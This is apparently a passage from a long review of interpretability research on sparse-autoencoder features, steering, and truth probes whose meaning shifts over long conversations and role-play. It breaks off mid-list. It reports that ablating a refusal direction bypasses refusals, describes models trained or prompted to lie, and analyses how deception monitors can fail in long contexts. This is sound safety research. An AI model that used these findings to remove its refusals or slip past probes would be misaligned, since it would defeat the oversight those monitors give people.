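A measure that accounts for differences in the right answer would give better evidence that a feature's effect changes. With multiple-choice questions, one can test whether a feature favors the right answer, whatever that answer is. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using Gemma 3 1B and 4B and eight sets of questions. They wrote each question in three formats, put the options in up to four orders, and measured how changing a feature affected the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers.

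Classifiers that used up to 1,000 SAE features at the final token separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.715, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the features that the researchers selected for intervention were not detectably more consistent than random active features in whether they helped or hurt the right answer across formats and orders. The effect of changing a selected feature in the question or the options grew steadily with the strength of the change in only 51.8% of cases. These changes corrected a wrong answer about once in 530 attempts, compared with once in 1,700 for random features.

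A feature that always does the same thing could still produce some of these reversals. For example, a feature that always favours the letter A will help when the right answer is labelled A and hurt when the same answer is labelled C. Nourbakhsh and colleagues screened out the features most closely tied to letters, formats and topics, but 26 of the 55 main features they tested still showed some connection to them. Many of the effects were also very small, which makes their signs less reliable.

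*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports clearer reversals. It treats a direction's influence on how much a model expresses a concept as the product of three factors:

influence = capacity × responsiveness × alignment

A direction's influence on the output is the product of its capacity, responsiveness and alignment, so a low value for any one of them is enough to make the direction ineffective. Capacity is how sensitive the output is to movement along the direction. Responsiveness is how easily the concept can come up in the current context, and alignment is how well the direction matches the model's representation of the concept in that context. Across four model families and 50 concepts, low responsiveness reduced the influence by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the influence, so that steering towards a concept suppressed it.

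This is harder to explain as the direction doing the same thing in every context, because the study measures the concept rather than a particular word. An auditor who found that a direction promoted a concept in one context couldn't assume that it would do so in another. However, the result is about directions in general, so it doesn't show how many SAE features behave this way.

### Labels that miss the effect

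Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with that feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this check is too narrow. Their *steering grid* varies the strength. It also compares steering one feature with steering several together, and with adding random directions that distort the activation to a similar degree.

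In Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" was most active in answers where the model wrote that it had no personal thoughts or emotions. Researchers asked the model eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" 12 times each at five steering strengths. Without steering, 87.5% of answers contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature lowered this figure to 34.4% at a moderate strength and to zero at the strongest setting, although the label suggests that it would stay high. In place of disclaimers, the model wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection".

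Amplification also damaged the writing, which weakens this evidence. At the moderate setting, only 12 of the 96 answers were varied and free of repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering. The added vector was about a third as long as a typical activation, so the feature may not behave this way at strengths that occur naturally.

A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered against it, disclaimers fell from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%, while the share of answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text remained about as varied as before. At least 61% of the answers must have contained both the disclaimer and the new voice, although the researchers describe one as replacing the other. An auditor who read the feature's label would expect the fall in disclaimers but would have no reason to expect the "we" voice.

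It isn't clear how often labels fail like this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features for similar switches and found one candidate, which they rejected after reading the outputs. They don't estimate how common the switches are, because by the time steering was strong enough to change Qwen's style, the text had usually become repetitive.

The grid also suggests that the effect of suppressing a feature can depend on whether other features are suppressed too. Recipes and car instructions stayed intact when any one of three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder, was suppressed. Suppressing all three together sometimes replaced the content with meaningless codes, as in a soup recipe whose main ingredient was "Tomato Vc. 100+". A strict test found such codes in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions and none of 360 for other sets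 of three features.

Suppressing three features also distorts the activation more than suppressing one. When the researchers suppressed the philosophy feature alone, strongly enough to match the distortion from suppressing all three, 1 of 90 outputs had the codes. The confidence intervals for 7 of 72 and 1 of 90 overlap slightly, so the results suggest, though not conclusively, that the combination matters and not just the amount of distortion.

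### Whether the model needs the feature

If removing a feature changes nothing, the model may not use it, or other features may make up for the loss. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that each represent a single word and its variants, so there is little doubt about their labels. They removed each feature wherever it was active and recorded the average change in its word's logit. In 178 of 208 layers, counting each combination of model and SAE separately, removing these features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing control features of similar strength.

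The effect was significant but small for ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the features. Removing one of these features lowered its word's logit by only 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of the word by about 6% if the other logits stay the same. For numbers, the average fall was 0.522, a reduction of about 41% in the odds. Removing features in late layers did more direct damage to the word's logit, while removing features in early layers disrupted the layers that followed.

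Cho and colleagues also checked whether a word could still be read from the activation after they removed its feature. They ranked all the words by how strongly the activation at that layer promoted them, and counted a word as recovered if its rank number had no more than about doubled. With LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama models, 96% to 98% of words recovered, compared with 62% to 71% for most of Google's GemmaScope SAEs.

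The paper attributes this gap to differences in SAE training, but the two collections are for different models, which could also explain it. Comparing SAEs on the same model is more informative. On Gemma 3 1B, 91% of words recovered with GemmaScope and 68% with another kind of SAE, but on Gemma 2 2B the two figures were close, at 71% and 68%. So the choice of SAE sometimes changes how much a model appears to depend on a feature. The scores are also averages over contexts, so a feature could be essential in a few texts and redundant in the rest.

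Features that are reliably active still need this test. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten features for people's names, all of which were active on every paraphrase of the test prompts. The three most selective features, for Sid, Eve and Adam, had the smallest effects when removed, so an auditor who ranked the features by selectivity would have put the least influential ones at the top. Across all ten, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, which could be chance with so few features.

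### The refusal feature

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that researchers can use a feature to debug a model only if their claim about it could turn out to be false. This requires a stable unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. They think many current claims fail for one of three reasons:

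- **Non-specific.** Changing the feature affects several behaviours, so its role is unclear.
- **Inconsistent.** The same change doesn't reliably have the same effect on similar inputs.
- **Underdetermined.** Several different features seem to influence the behaviour, and there is no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

These standards are sensible, and a diffuse feature could still meet them. For example, the claim "Removing this feature lowers the score of whatever followed the pattern" covers many different words, but one prompt where it failed would count against it.

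Their main example of instability is a feature for refusing harmful requests. They say researchers identified it from chat data and it failed to generalise when the model received web text. The experiment they cite, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024), didn't test this. It compared two dictionaries for one small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on activations from web text and the other on activations from chats. Both had 32,768 entries and used 400 million tokens and the same training settings.

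Kissane and colleagues found a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, then tried to rebuild it from each dictionary's entries. They needed more than 32 entries from the web-text dictionary to approximate the direction better than one entry from the chat dictionary did. The closest entry in the web-text dictionary seemed to be about harm in general and was often active on words like "bomb", while the closest in the chat dictionary was active mostly at the end of harmful requests. Removing this chat entry's direction from the model bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the original refusal direction.

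The web-text dictionary therefore lacked a good entry for refusal, probably because harmful instructions are rare on the web. This is a gap in the dictionary's coverage rather than a change in what a feature does. An auditor who examined a chat model with a web-text dictionary could still find no clear sign of refusal, but training the dictionary on chats would fix that. Supporting Lee and colleagues' description would require testing what the chat dictionary's refusal entry does when the model reads web text. Kissane and colleagues tested its effect only on harmful instructions.

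## Whether a direction keeps its meaning through a conversation

A direction that passes every test on short prompts could still come to indicate something else as a conversation goes on. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a "factual" direction kept separating true answers from false ones through whole conversations. Their opposite-day experiment was a preliminary step.

### The margin score

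Most of the experiments used the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, which kept "yes" and "no" equally likely to be right. They put both answers after every question, whichever the model would have chosen, and recorded the activation x at the answer. The probe gives each activation a score

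φ = w·x + c

where w is the direction and c is a constant. A positive score means that the probe classifies the answer as true. To summarize a set of questions, they compute

margin = [φ(true answer 1) − φ(false answer 1)] + [φ(true answer 2) − φ(false answer 2)] + …

Suppose a set has two questions. Before a conversation, the true answers score 2 and 3 and the false ones −2 and −1, so the margin is 4 + 4 = 8. Afterwards, the true answers score −1 and 1 and the false ones 2 and 0, so the margin is −3 + 1 = −2. The false answers now score higher overall, although the probe still scores the true answer higher on the second question.

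The margin doesn't change when all the answers shift equally. Some shift of this kind occurred in one of the conversations below, where true and false answers both moved towards the "false" side. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score would still be sensitive to such a shift.

### A better probe that still inverts

The researchers had fitted their first probe, which inverted on opposite day, only on questions with no preceding text. A direction for ethical answers inverted in the same way. Both directions also inverted in Qwen3 14B, an Alibaba model, though less clearly.

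Lampinen and colleagues then fitted a new probe on general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling the true answers as true in both cases. The probe's direction can't simply indicate the answer the user asked for, because on opposite day that answer is false.

The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One, published by other researchers, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At several points, the researchers measured the margin for general facts and for questions on each conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

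The margin for general facts stayed positive. For the questions on the topic it became negative in both conversations, even with the new probe. Gemma's own answers changed too:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After opposite-day prompt | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
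| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result. Whether a language model has experiences is disputed, so what counts as "correct" in the consciousness row depends on the researchers' view.

The stability of the general facts is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer for their probe partly by how well it classified general facts during these same conversations. However, the pattern was much the same at other layers, from about a third of the way through the model onwards. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labelled examples, was less reliable. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

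### Changing sides, telling stories and steering

The researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could. The result was similar, so the inversion doesn't depend on replaying someone else's words.

They also replayed a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin went back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. In another test, they extended the chakras conversation by having the user ask the model to review its answers and the model criticise them. The margin for the chakras questions moved much of the way back but stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

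Stories changed the margin far less than the conversations did. It hardly changed after Gemma had supposedly written a story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested. The inversion was slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because the smaller model makes less use of the conversation.

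To steer Gemma, Lampinen and colleagues used a different direction, taken from the token before the answer, that predicts whether the answer will be "yes". With no prior conversation, adding it made Gemma say "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction made Gemma say "no" more often when asked about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, adding it still made Gemma say "yes" more often, so an auditor who checked only that conversation would have concluded that the direction was safe to use in long contexts.

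The steering result doesn't show that the inverted "factual" direction affects Gemma's output. The main experiment measures that direction when the answer is already present, which makes its causal role hard to test. Lampinen and colleagues also note that they used few conversations, that asking a question may change the role the model is playing, and that they don't know the mechanism.

### Three explanations

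The negative margins have at least three possible explanations, and they would mean different things for an audit:

- **The direction's meaning changed.** It used to indicate truth and now indicates something else. The scores for general facts should then become unreliable too, and a probe fitted inside the conversation should find truth along a different direction.
- **The model's verdicts changed.** The direction still indicates what the model treats as true, and the model now treats other claims about chakras as true. General facts should be unaffected. The model should also defend the new claims when challenged and reason from them, and no probe should be able to recover the old verdicts.
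- **The direction always depended on the role.** It indicates what is true according to the character the model is playing. The rule is constant and its result varies, as with Kaplan's "I". The scores should change whenever the role does, and the activation may still contain the original verdicts somewhere else.

The stable scores for general facts are evidence against the direction's meaning having changed completely. They are consistent with both of the other explanations, because someone who believes in chakras can also know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

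The results of the scripted argument support the role explanation, because otherwise the model would have to change its verdict with every message. The weak effect of stories fits too, since someone who writes a story about people living in the sun isn't claiming that they do. Lampinen and colleagues also favour this explanation. The partial recovery after the model's self-criticism fits less well, because a model playing a critic of its earlier answers should score the claims about chakras as false. Perhaps one exchange wasn't enough to replace the earlier role.

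None of this rules out verdicts that change quickly. A better test is whether the activation still encodes the original verdict while the model outputs the opposite.

### Whether the truth is still recoverable

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can invert while the truth remains easy to read. In a simple game, a model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, and should tell it to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies could be tracking either the true value or the answer the model should give, because the two are always the same there. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

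Jayabahu scores probes from 0 (every case ranked the wrong way round) to 1 (every case ranked correctly), with 0.5 as chance. With rivals, the truth and the answer to give are always opposites, so a probe's scores for the two must add up to 1. In a Gemma 2 9B that had learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time, the probe fitted on allies scored 0.006 for truth at the final layer, and therefore 0.994 for the answer to give. A probe fitted on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations.

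Lampinen and colleagues suspected this problem in their first probe and used a second to remedy it, but the remedy may not have gone far enough. Someone playing opposite day still knows that the Earth is smaller than the sun, so in every example used to fit the second probe, what was true was also what the character believed. The two differ only when the character believes something false, as in the chakras conversation. To separate them, one would have to fit a probe on many such conversations, with the true answers labelled as true, and then test it on new ones.

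Jayabahu's success doesn't guarantee that this would work. The probe fitted on both groups had about twice as many examples, and these included labelled lies, which an auditor may not have. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe could have been reading a retained copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. On one Gemma model, a probe fitted on both groups was at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model lied reliably in this version.

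A probe can also detect the truth without finding what the model uses to produce its answers. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

Fitting a new probe for every context creates a different problem, because it can make the model's representation of truth look inverted when it isn't. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B on 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on the allies in each variant scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rivals, but one probe, fitted on a separate reference instruction and left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on all 14 variants. Most of the apparent variation came from refitting. Lampinen and colleagues kept their direction fixed during each conversation, so refitting can't explain the inversion they found.

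### Whether playing a role changes the verdicts

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looked for changed verdicts more directly. The study had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a probe fitted on ordinary true and false statements to score false claims. It compared the scores for claims the figure would have believed with those for claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected.

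Prompting the model with a description of the character made it identify as that character in every test. The probe's scores for the character's false beliefs were only slightly higher than those for other falsehoods, but this held for all 15 characters, so the role had a small effect. Another direction, almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, distinguished what the character would have endorsed from what it would have rejected. In this case, the model seems to represent what is true separately from what the character believes.

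Training changed more than prompting did. On a scale where 0 is the average score of a false statement and 1 that of a true one, Sturgeon and colleagues found these changes in Llama:

| Training | Rise in score of false claims | Model defends claims when challenged | Model reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples of the character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A fuller character-training method | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
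| Narrow training that makes the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row concerns harmful falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, rather than a historical character's beliefs. It is the best evidence here that verdicts changed, because the scores, the defence of the claims and the reasoning all changed together. The truth directions before and after training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, so training can change which direction indicates truth as well as which claims score as true.

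These results seem to conflict with the inversions that Lampinen and colleagues found without any training. This may be because a prompt such as "you are Darwin" makes the pretence explicit, as a story does, while a long conversation only contains statements attributed to the model. The two studies also used different models, claims and probes. Nobody seems to have run the tests in the table on the chakras conversation, by challenging the model's claims or asking it to reason from them.

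*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) found that a model can keep an earlier premise even when social pressure changes its answer. Ni and Zou asked models to complete statements such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. A model has to identify Spain to answer "Madrid", but nobody in the conversation names Spain. Other speakers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome", and some models changed their answers to match.

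The researchers decoded the activation just before the new answer into words. In cases where Qwen3.5-4B gave in, the original unstated link, such as a country, appeared in the top 100 words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated one. The difference was 22 to 24 points in two other models and only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. With the model's earlier answer hidden, the difference was 25 to 43 points in all four models, so the link wasn't just being recovered from that answer.

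The link behind the other speakers' answer was also readable in the activations of the first three models, so those activations contained both premises, and a list of features could in principle show both. Ni and Zou call the original link a represented premise rather than a belief. Their result makes it less likely that a new answer always replaces the old verdict, though they tested simple facts and not a long conversation about chakras.

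### Whether the truth direction itself turns

If context changes which direction indicates truth, one should be able to measure the turn. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, prompted four models to support or refute the same statement, with and without a relevant passage of text. They subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one, which gives a "truth vector" v for each condition, and computed the angle between the two vectors:

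cos θ = (v_context · v_no context) / (‖v_context‖ ‖v_no context‖)

The angle between the vectors was roughly 90 degrees in early layers, became much smaller in the middle layers, and then either levelled off or grew again in later layers. It never reached zero, and it was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed.

Context does turn the vector, which gives some support to the idea that a direction's meaning can change. But to explain an inversion, the vector would have to turn more than 90 degrees, because only then does its component along the old direction change sign. If its length stays the same, a turn of 60 degrees halves that component, and a turn of 90 degrees reduces it to zero. Turning from roughly perpendicular to more similar wouldn't be enough. The vectors may also contain more than truth, such as the difference between supporting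 and refuting a claim.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that instructing a model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the directions that probes learn and how well they transfer to other tasks.

### Familiar words in a new arrangement

Context can also rearrange the representations of ordinary words. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the random-walk task that Lubana and colleagues later used. In this task, unrelated words are placed on an imaginary grid, and the model reads the sequence of words visited by a random walk across it. With enough of this context, Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for the words formed a grid when plotted along their two main directions of variation.

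In a version with a ring instead of a grid, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as expected for two fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as they were in the prompt.

The researchers then arranged the days of the week in an order that conflicted with the usual one. The usual ring of days stayed in the two main directions, and the new ring appeared in the next two. This result is fairly favorable to a fixed dictionary, because the old directions kept their meaning. But an auditor would still need entries for the new directions, and a label such as "Monday" wouldn't describe the role that the prompt had given the word.

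Researchers disagree about how much the new arrangement means. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes the model's success at predicting the next word to a simple rule: if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, predict "bird" after "apple" again. The grid could be a by-product of parts of the model that mix each word's activation with the previous word's, since the previous word in this task is always a neighbour.

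Mixing alone can produce such a shape. Suppose ten words sit on a ring, and each has a vector of length 1 perpendicular to all the others. If the average of its two neighbours' original vectors is added to each word's vector, adjacent words have a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart have 0.17, and words further apart still have 0. The vectors then reflect the ring, although no step computed its layout.

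Disabling parts of the model gave some support to this explanation. Normally the model put about 90% of its probability on valid next words. Disabling the 32 components that best matched the copying rule reduced this to about 40% but left the grid intact. Disabling the 32 that attended most strongly to the previous word reduced it to about 30% and disrupted the grid. Disabling 32 others at random left it at about 85%. However, the simple mixing account doesn't explain why the grid takes so many words to appear.

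Models also have trouble using the arrangement for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same kind of structure in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. The models could continue the walk directly, but often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, even though the structure was just as clear. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely inert. When Lubana and colleagues edited such a representation, the model's predictions did change, but only for some of the words. A rearrangement visible in the activations may therefore have little effect on what the model does next.

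### Fitting probes on many contexts

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one direction could track truthfulness across very different contexts. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted on one kind of truth, such as scientific facts or facts about fictional worlds, generally worked on the others. They scored about 0.55, close to chance, on two kinds of lying, in which the model either changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert or pretended to be a dishonest person at the user's request. A probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on every one.

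When the user had asked for dishonesty, Ying and colleagues labeled true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. A direction that does well on this set and on ordinary facts therefore can't be tracking literal truth. It is closer to "what an honest speaker would say here", which is also a constant rule whose results vary. Jayabahu's mixed probe, fitted with different labels, tracked literal truth in both settings. A model can evidently contain both kinds of direction, and the analyst's choice of examples and labels determines which one a probe finds.

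The general direction was also worse for steering. Adding directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased a smaller Llama model's preference for correct answers on average, while adding the general direction slightly reduced it. A direction that works for monitoring across contexts may therefore not be one the model relies on.

Some directions carry over without this extra fitting. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested probes for which side of an issue a model favours. The model was advocating a position, discussing a hypothetical case or advising a person, and a probe fitted on one of these tasks worked on the other two. On public policy questions, a model called Ministral almost always went along with the user's opinion, yet the probe identified the side Ministral itself favoured with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

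Long contexts are harder for probes. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that truth probes transferred well to short conversations that ended in a lie, but less well when the lie came earlier. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind had to design a new kind of probe to detect misuse in long prompts, and has since deployed probes that detect requests for help with cyber attacks. Detecting these requests is a different task from detecting truth, but it shows that a probe designed for long contexts can be useful in them.

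### From probes to dictionary entries

SAE training uses no labels for truth, so it doesn't favour a feature for literal truth over one for what the current character believes. If the person or model labelling the feature sees only ordinary text, where the two nearly always agree, the label "factual statement" will seem to fit either feature.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge statements honestly, dishonestly or with no instruction either way. Average feature activity was similar for the honest and neutral prompts but quite different for the dishonest one, especially in the early and middle layers. Certain features consistently responded to the dishonest instruction. An auditor might notice from the active features that the context had changed, even if a "factual" feature had become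 misleading.

But an instruction to lie is much more explicit than a conversation that gradually leads a model to describe itself as a god. Long and colleagues also compared features between prompts and did not check whether any one feature kept its meaning. A direct test would be to find features that are active on true answers about chakras before the conversation and check whether the same features are active on the false answers afterwards.

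## What unit of meaning an auditor could check

Running that test on the chakras conversation would show what a few features track in one kind of conversation. To reuse the result, an auditor has to decide what to attach it to. It could be a feature and its label, a feature in certain contexts, a group of features, or something that isn't a dictionary entry at all. Five tests help to compare these options:

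1. **Recurrence.** Can an auditor find the same unit again after someone retrains the tool?
2. **Activity.** Does the unit's description predict when it will be active in new contexts?
3. **Effects.** Does the description predict what changes when someone removes or amplifies the unit?
4. **Visible failure.** If the description is wrong, will the auditor find out?
5. **Coverage.** How much of the activation do units of this kind account for?

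### A feature with a bare label

Recurrence varies a lot between features, as Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. A label usually predicts a feature's activity fairly well on text like the examples the label came from, but it predicts the feature's effects less well. Labels are weakest on the fourth test, because a bare label such as "deception" doesn't show where anyone has tried it, so readers can't tell a tested use from an untested one.

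Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, argue that labels written from examples describe what the examples have in common, not what the feature represents. They trained Gemma 3 models to write a label from the feature's direction alone. Labels from the best version of the largest model matched existing labels for 52% of ordinary test features and 56% of those with the best-supported labels. In a much deeper layer, only about 25% matched. The existing labels were themselves written from examples, so a mismatch doesn't show which label is wrong.

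The method also works on separately trained dictionaries, so labeling a new dictionary after retraining takes less work. But a label based on the direction alone leaves out the encoder's weights, which determine when the feature is active.

### A label with a record of where it works

*From Correlation to Cause* recommends grading claims about features by reliability instead of trusting them all equally. An auditor could do this by recording which kinds of context each label has been tested in and its error rate in each.

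Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is meant to detect a behaviour that occurs in 1% of cases. In short prompts, the feature is active in 90% of the cases with the behaviour and 2% of those without it. The chance that an alarm is right is then

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.0090 / 0.0288 ≈ 31%

In long role-play, the feature is active in 40% of the cases with the behaviour and 10% of those without it:

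(0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.0040 / 0.1030 ≈ 4%

The audit record for 10,000 cases of each kind would look like this:

| Invented audit record | Short prompts | Long role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the behaviour | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 40 |
| False alarms | 198 | 990 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 31% | 4% |
| Chance of the behaviour when there is no alarm | 0.1% | 0.7% |

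The feature and its label are the same in both columns. An auditor who had only the label, and had learned to trust it on short prompts, would expect about one alarm in three to be right. In role-play, only about one in 26 is right. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring in role-play, because it lowers the chance of the behaviour only from 1% to 0.7%.

The record also has to state how many tests support it. Suppose an auditor checks the feature on 300 independent short prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound applies only to the kind of context the auditor sampled, so it doesn't cover role-play. Three hundred rewordings of one prompt wouldn't justify the bound, because they aren't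 independent.

This bound is weaker than it sounds when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of cases, a feature that was never active would be wrong only in those cases, so it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. To show that the feature misses fewer than 1% of the cases with the behaviour, the auditor needs 300 such cases and no misses. Finding them in ordinary traffic would mean searching about 30,000 cases.

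Someone also has to decide what counts as one kind of context. "Role-play" could include both a conversation in which a user asks for a story and one that gradually leads a model to describe itself as a god, and the feature might work in only one. Splitting the category makes the record more accurate but requires another set of tests. As with word senses, no neutral rule determines when to stop splitting.

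### A rule from context to content

For a pointer-like feature, such as Hoang and colleagues' copying feature, an auditor could record a rule instead of a label, similar to Kaplan's rule for "I". The rule might be "promotes the word that followed this pattern earlier in the prompt".

To test the rule on a new prompt, the auditor works out which word the rule picks, removes the feature, and checks whether that word's score falls more than any other's. A wrong rule would rarely pass by luck, because the model has many thousands of words to choose from. Failures are easy to see, because any prompt where another word's score falls most counts against the rule. The auditor can't test the label "copying" this way until someone turns it into a rule.

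The test works only if the auditor can apply the rule without looking at the result. This is easy for "the word that followed this pattern" and harder for "what an honest speaker would say here". If the second rule fails in a role-play, the auditor can decide afterwards that an honest speaker would have said something else. Travis's point about "green" applies to such a rule, because its wording can be fixed and still leave open what counts as following it. It also isn't clear how many features have a rule short enough to write down.

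### A group of features or a subspace

A group of features can recur across dictionaries even when the individual features don't. In the earlier example, one dictionary described a plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. An activation at (1.73, 1) in the plane is about 2.3 units at 0 degrees plus 1.2 at 120 in the first dictionary, and about 2.3 units at 60 degrees plus 1.2 at 300 in the second. The two descriptions share no features, but both add up to (1.73, 1), so an auditor who records the position in the plane gets the same answer from either.

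Some concepts may also need more than one direction. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SAEs can represent a curved set of activations either with a group of features that spans the whole curve or with features that each cover a small piece of it. In the second case, labeling the features one at a time would be like naming 32 parts of the week without noticing that they form a circle.

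Their results support using a group of output directions as the unit of meaning for some features. When removing a feature moves the output in only a few directions, an auditor could record those directions and check whether the feature's effect on a new prompt stays within them. Most features in their tests didn't have this structure.

But a group is harder to describe than a single feature. The position (1.73, 1) isn't a claim anyone can dispute until someone has worked out what different parts of the plane mean. An auditor also learns very little from finding an activation in a large subspace. The subspace that GPT-2's unstable features occupied is so large that a random activation would have roughly 60% of its squared length inside it.

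### A feature of a whole passage

A plan to deceive someone may take several sentences, while an ordinary SAE describes one token at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead train SAEs on passages of 32 to 512 tokens, which they call chunks. They average the activations h₁ to h_L of a chunk with L tokens:

μ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

The *Mean-Chunk* SAE reconstructs μ, the average for a chunk, from a few features. The *Cross-Chunk* SAE uses the same input to predict the average for the neighbouring chunk. Two passages from one document tend to share a subject but not exact wording, so predicting one from the other should favour features that represent the subject. A third design is trained on both reconstruction and prediction.

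The researchers trained these and two token-level SAEs, each with 65,536 features, on the same billion tokens of activations from Qwen3.5-9B. A judge model then examined 1,000 random features from each SAE. A feature passed if at least six of ten strong examples shared a concept that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern couldn't explain. In the Mean-Chunk SAE, 34.8% of the features passed, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary token-level SAE.

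Chunk features also depended less on particular words. People often use a word like "wait" to signal that they are switching to another line of reasoning. When Wang and colleagues removed such cues from passages containing these switches, a Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. On the original reasoning passages, however, a token-level SAE had the best detection rate overall.

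Averaging can hide brief activity. If a feature has a strength of 5 on one token in a chunk of 256 and is inactive on the rest, its average strength is about 0.02. A feature related to deleting a file might therefore be strongly active for a moment and barely show up in the average.

Coverage is also hard to compare with that of an ordinary SAE. The Mean-Chunk SAE explains about 94% of the variance in its target, but that target is the average of the tokens' activations. If two tokens have the activations (3, 1) and (−3, 1), their average is (0, 1), and a perfect reconstruction of that average would not show how the tokens differ. For Cross-Chunk, Wang and colleagues divide the score by that of a separately trained predictor without the sparsity limit, which explains only 68% of the variance in the neighbouring chunk.

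The biggest limitation for context shifts is that Wang and colleagues ran the model on each chunk separately, so the activations contain nothing from earlier in the document. Someone could apply the same SAE to chunks from a long conversation, but these results don't show whether its features would keep their meaning there.

The evidence on effects is also incomplete. Mean-Chunk features scored best for steering, but each feature's score came from whichever strength worked best for it. The study's uncertainty ranges cover variation between examples or features, not between training runs, so they don't show whether another run would produce the same chunk features.

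### A fresh description of each activation

An auditor could also do without a list and ask for a new description of every activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to do this in May. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

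1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h in the place where it would normally receive a word's embedding. It writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs.
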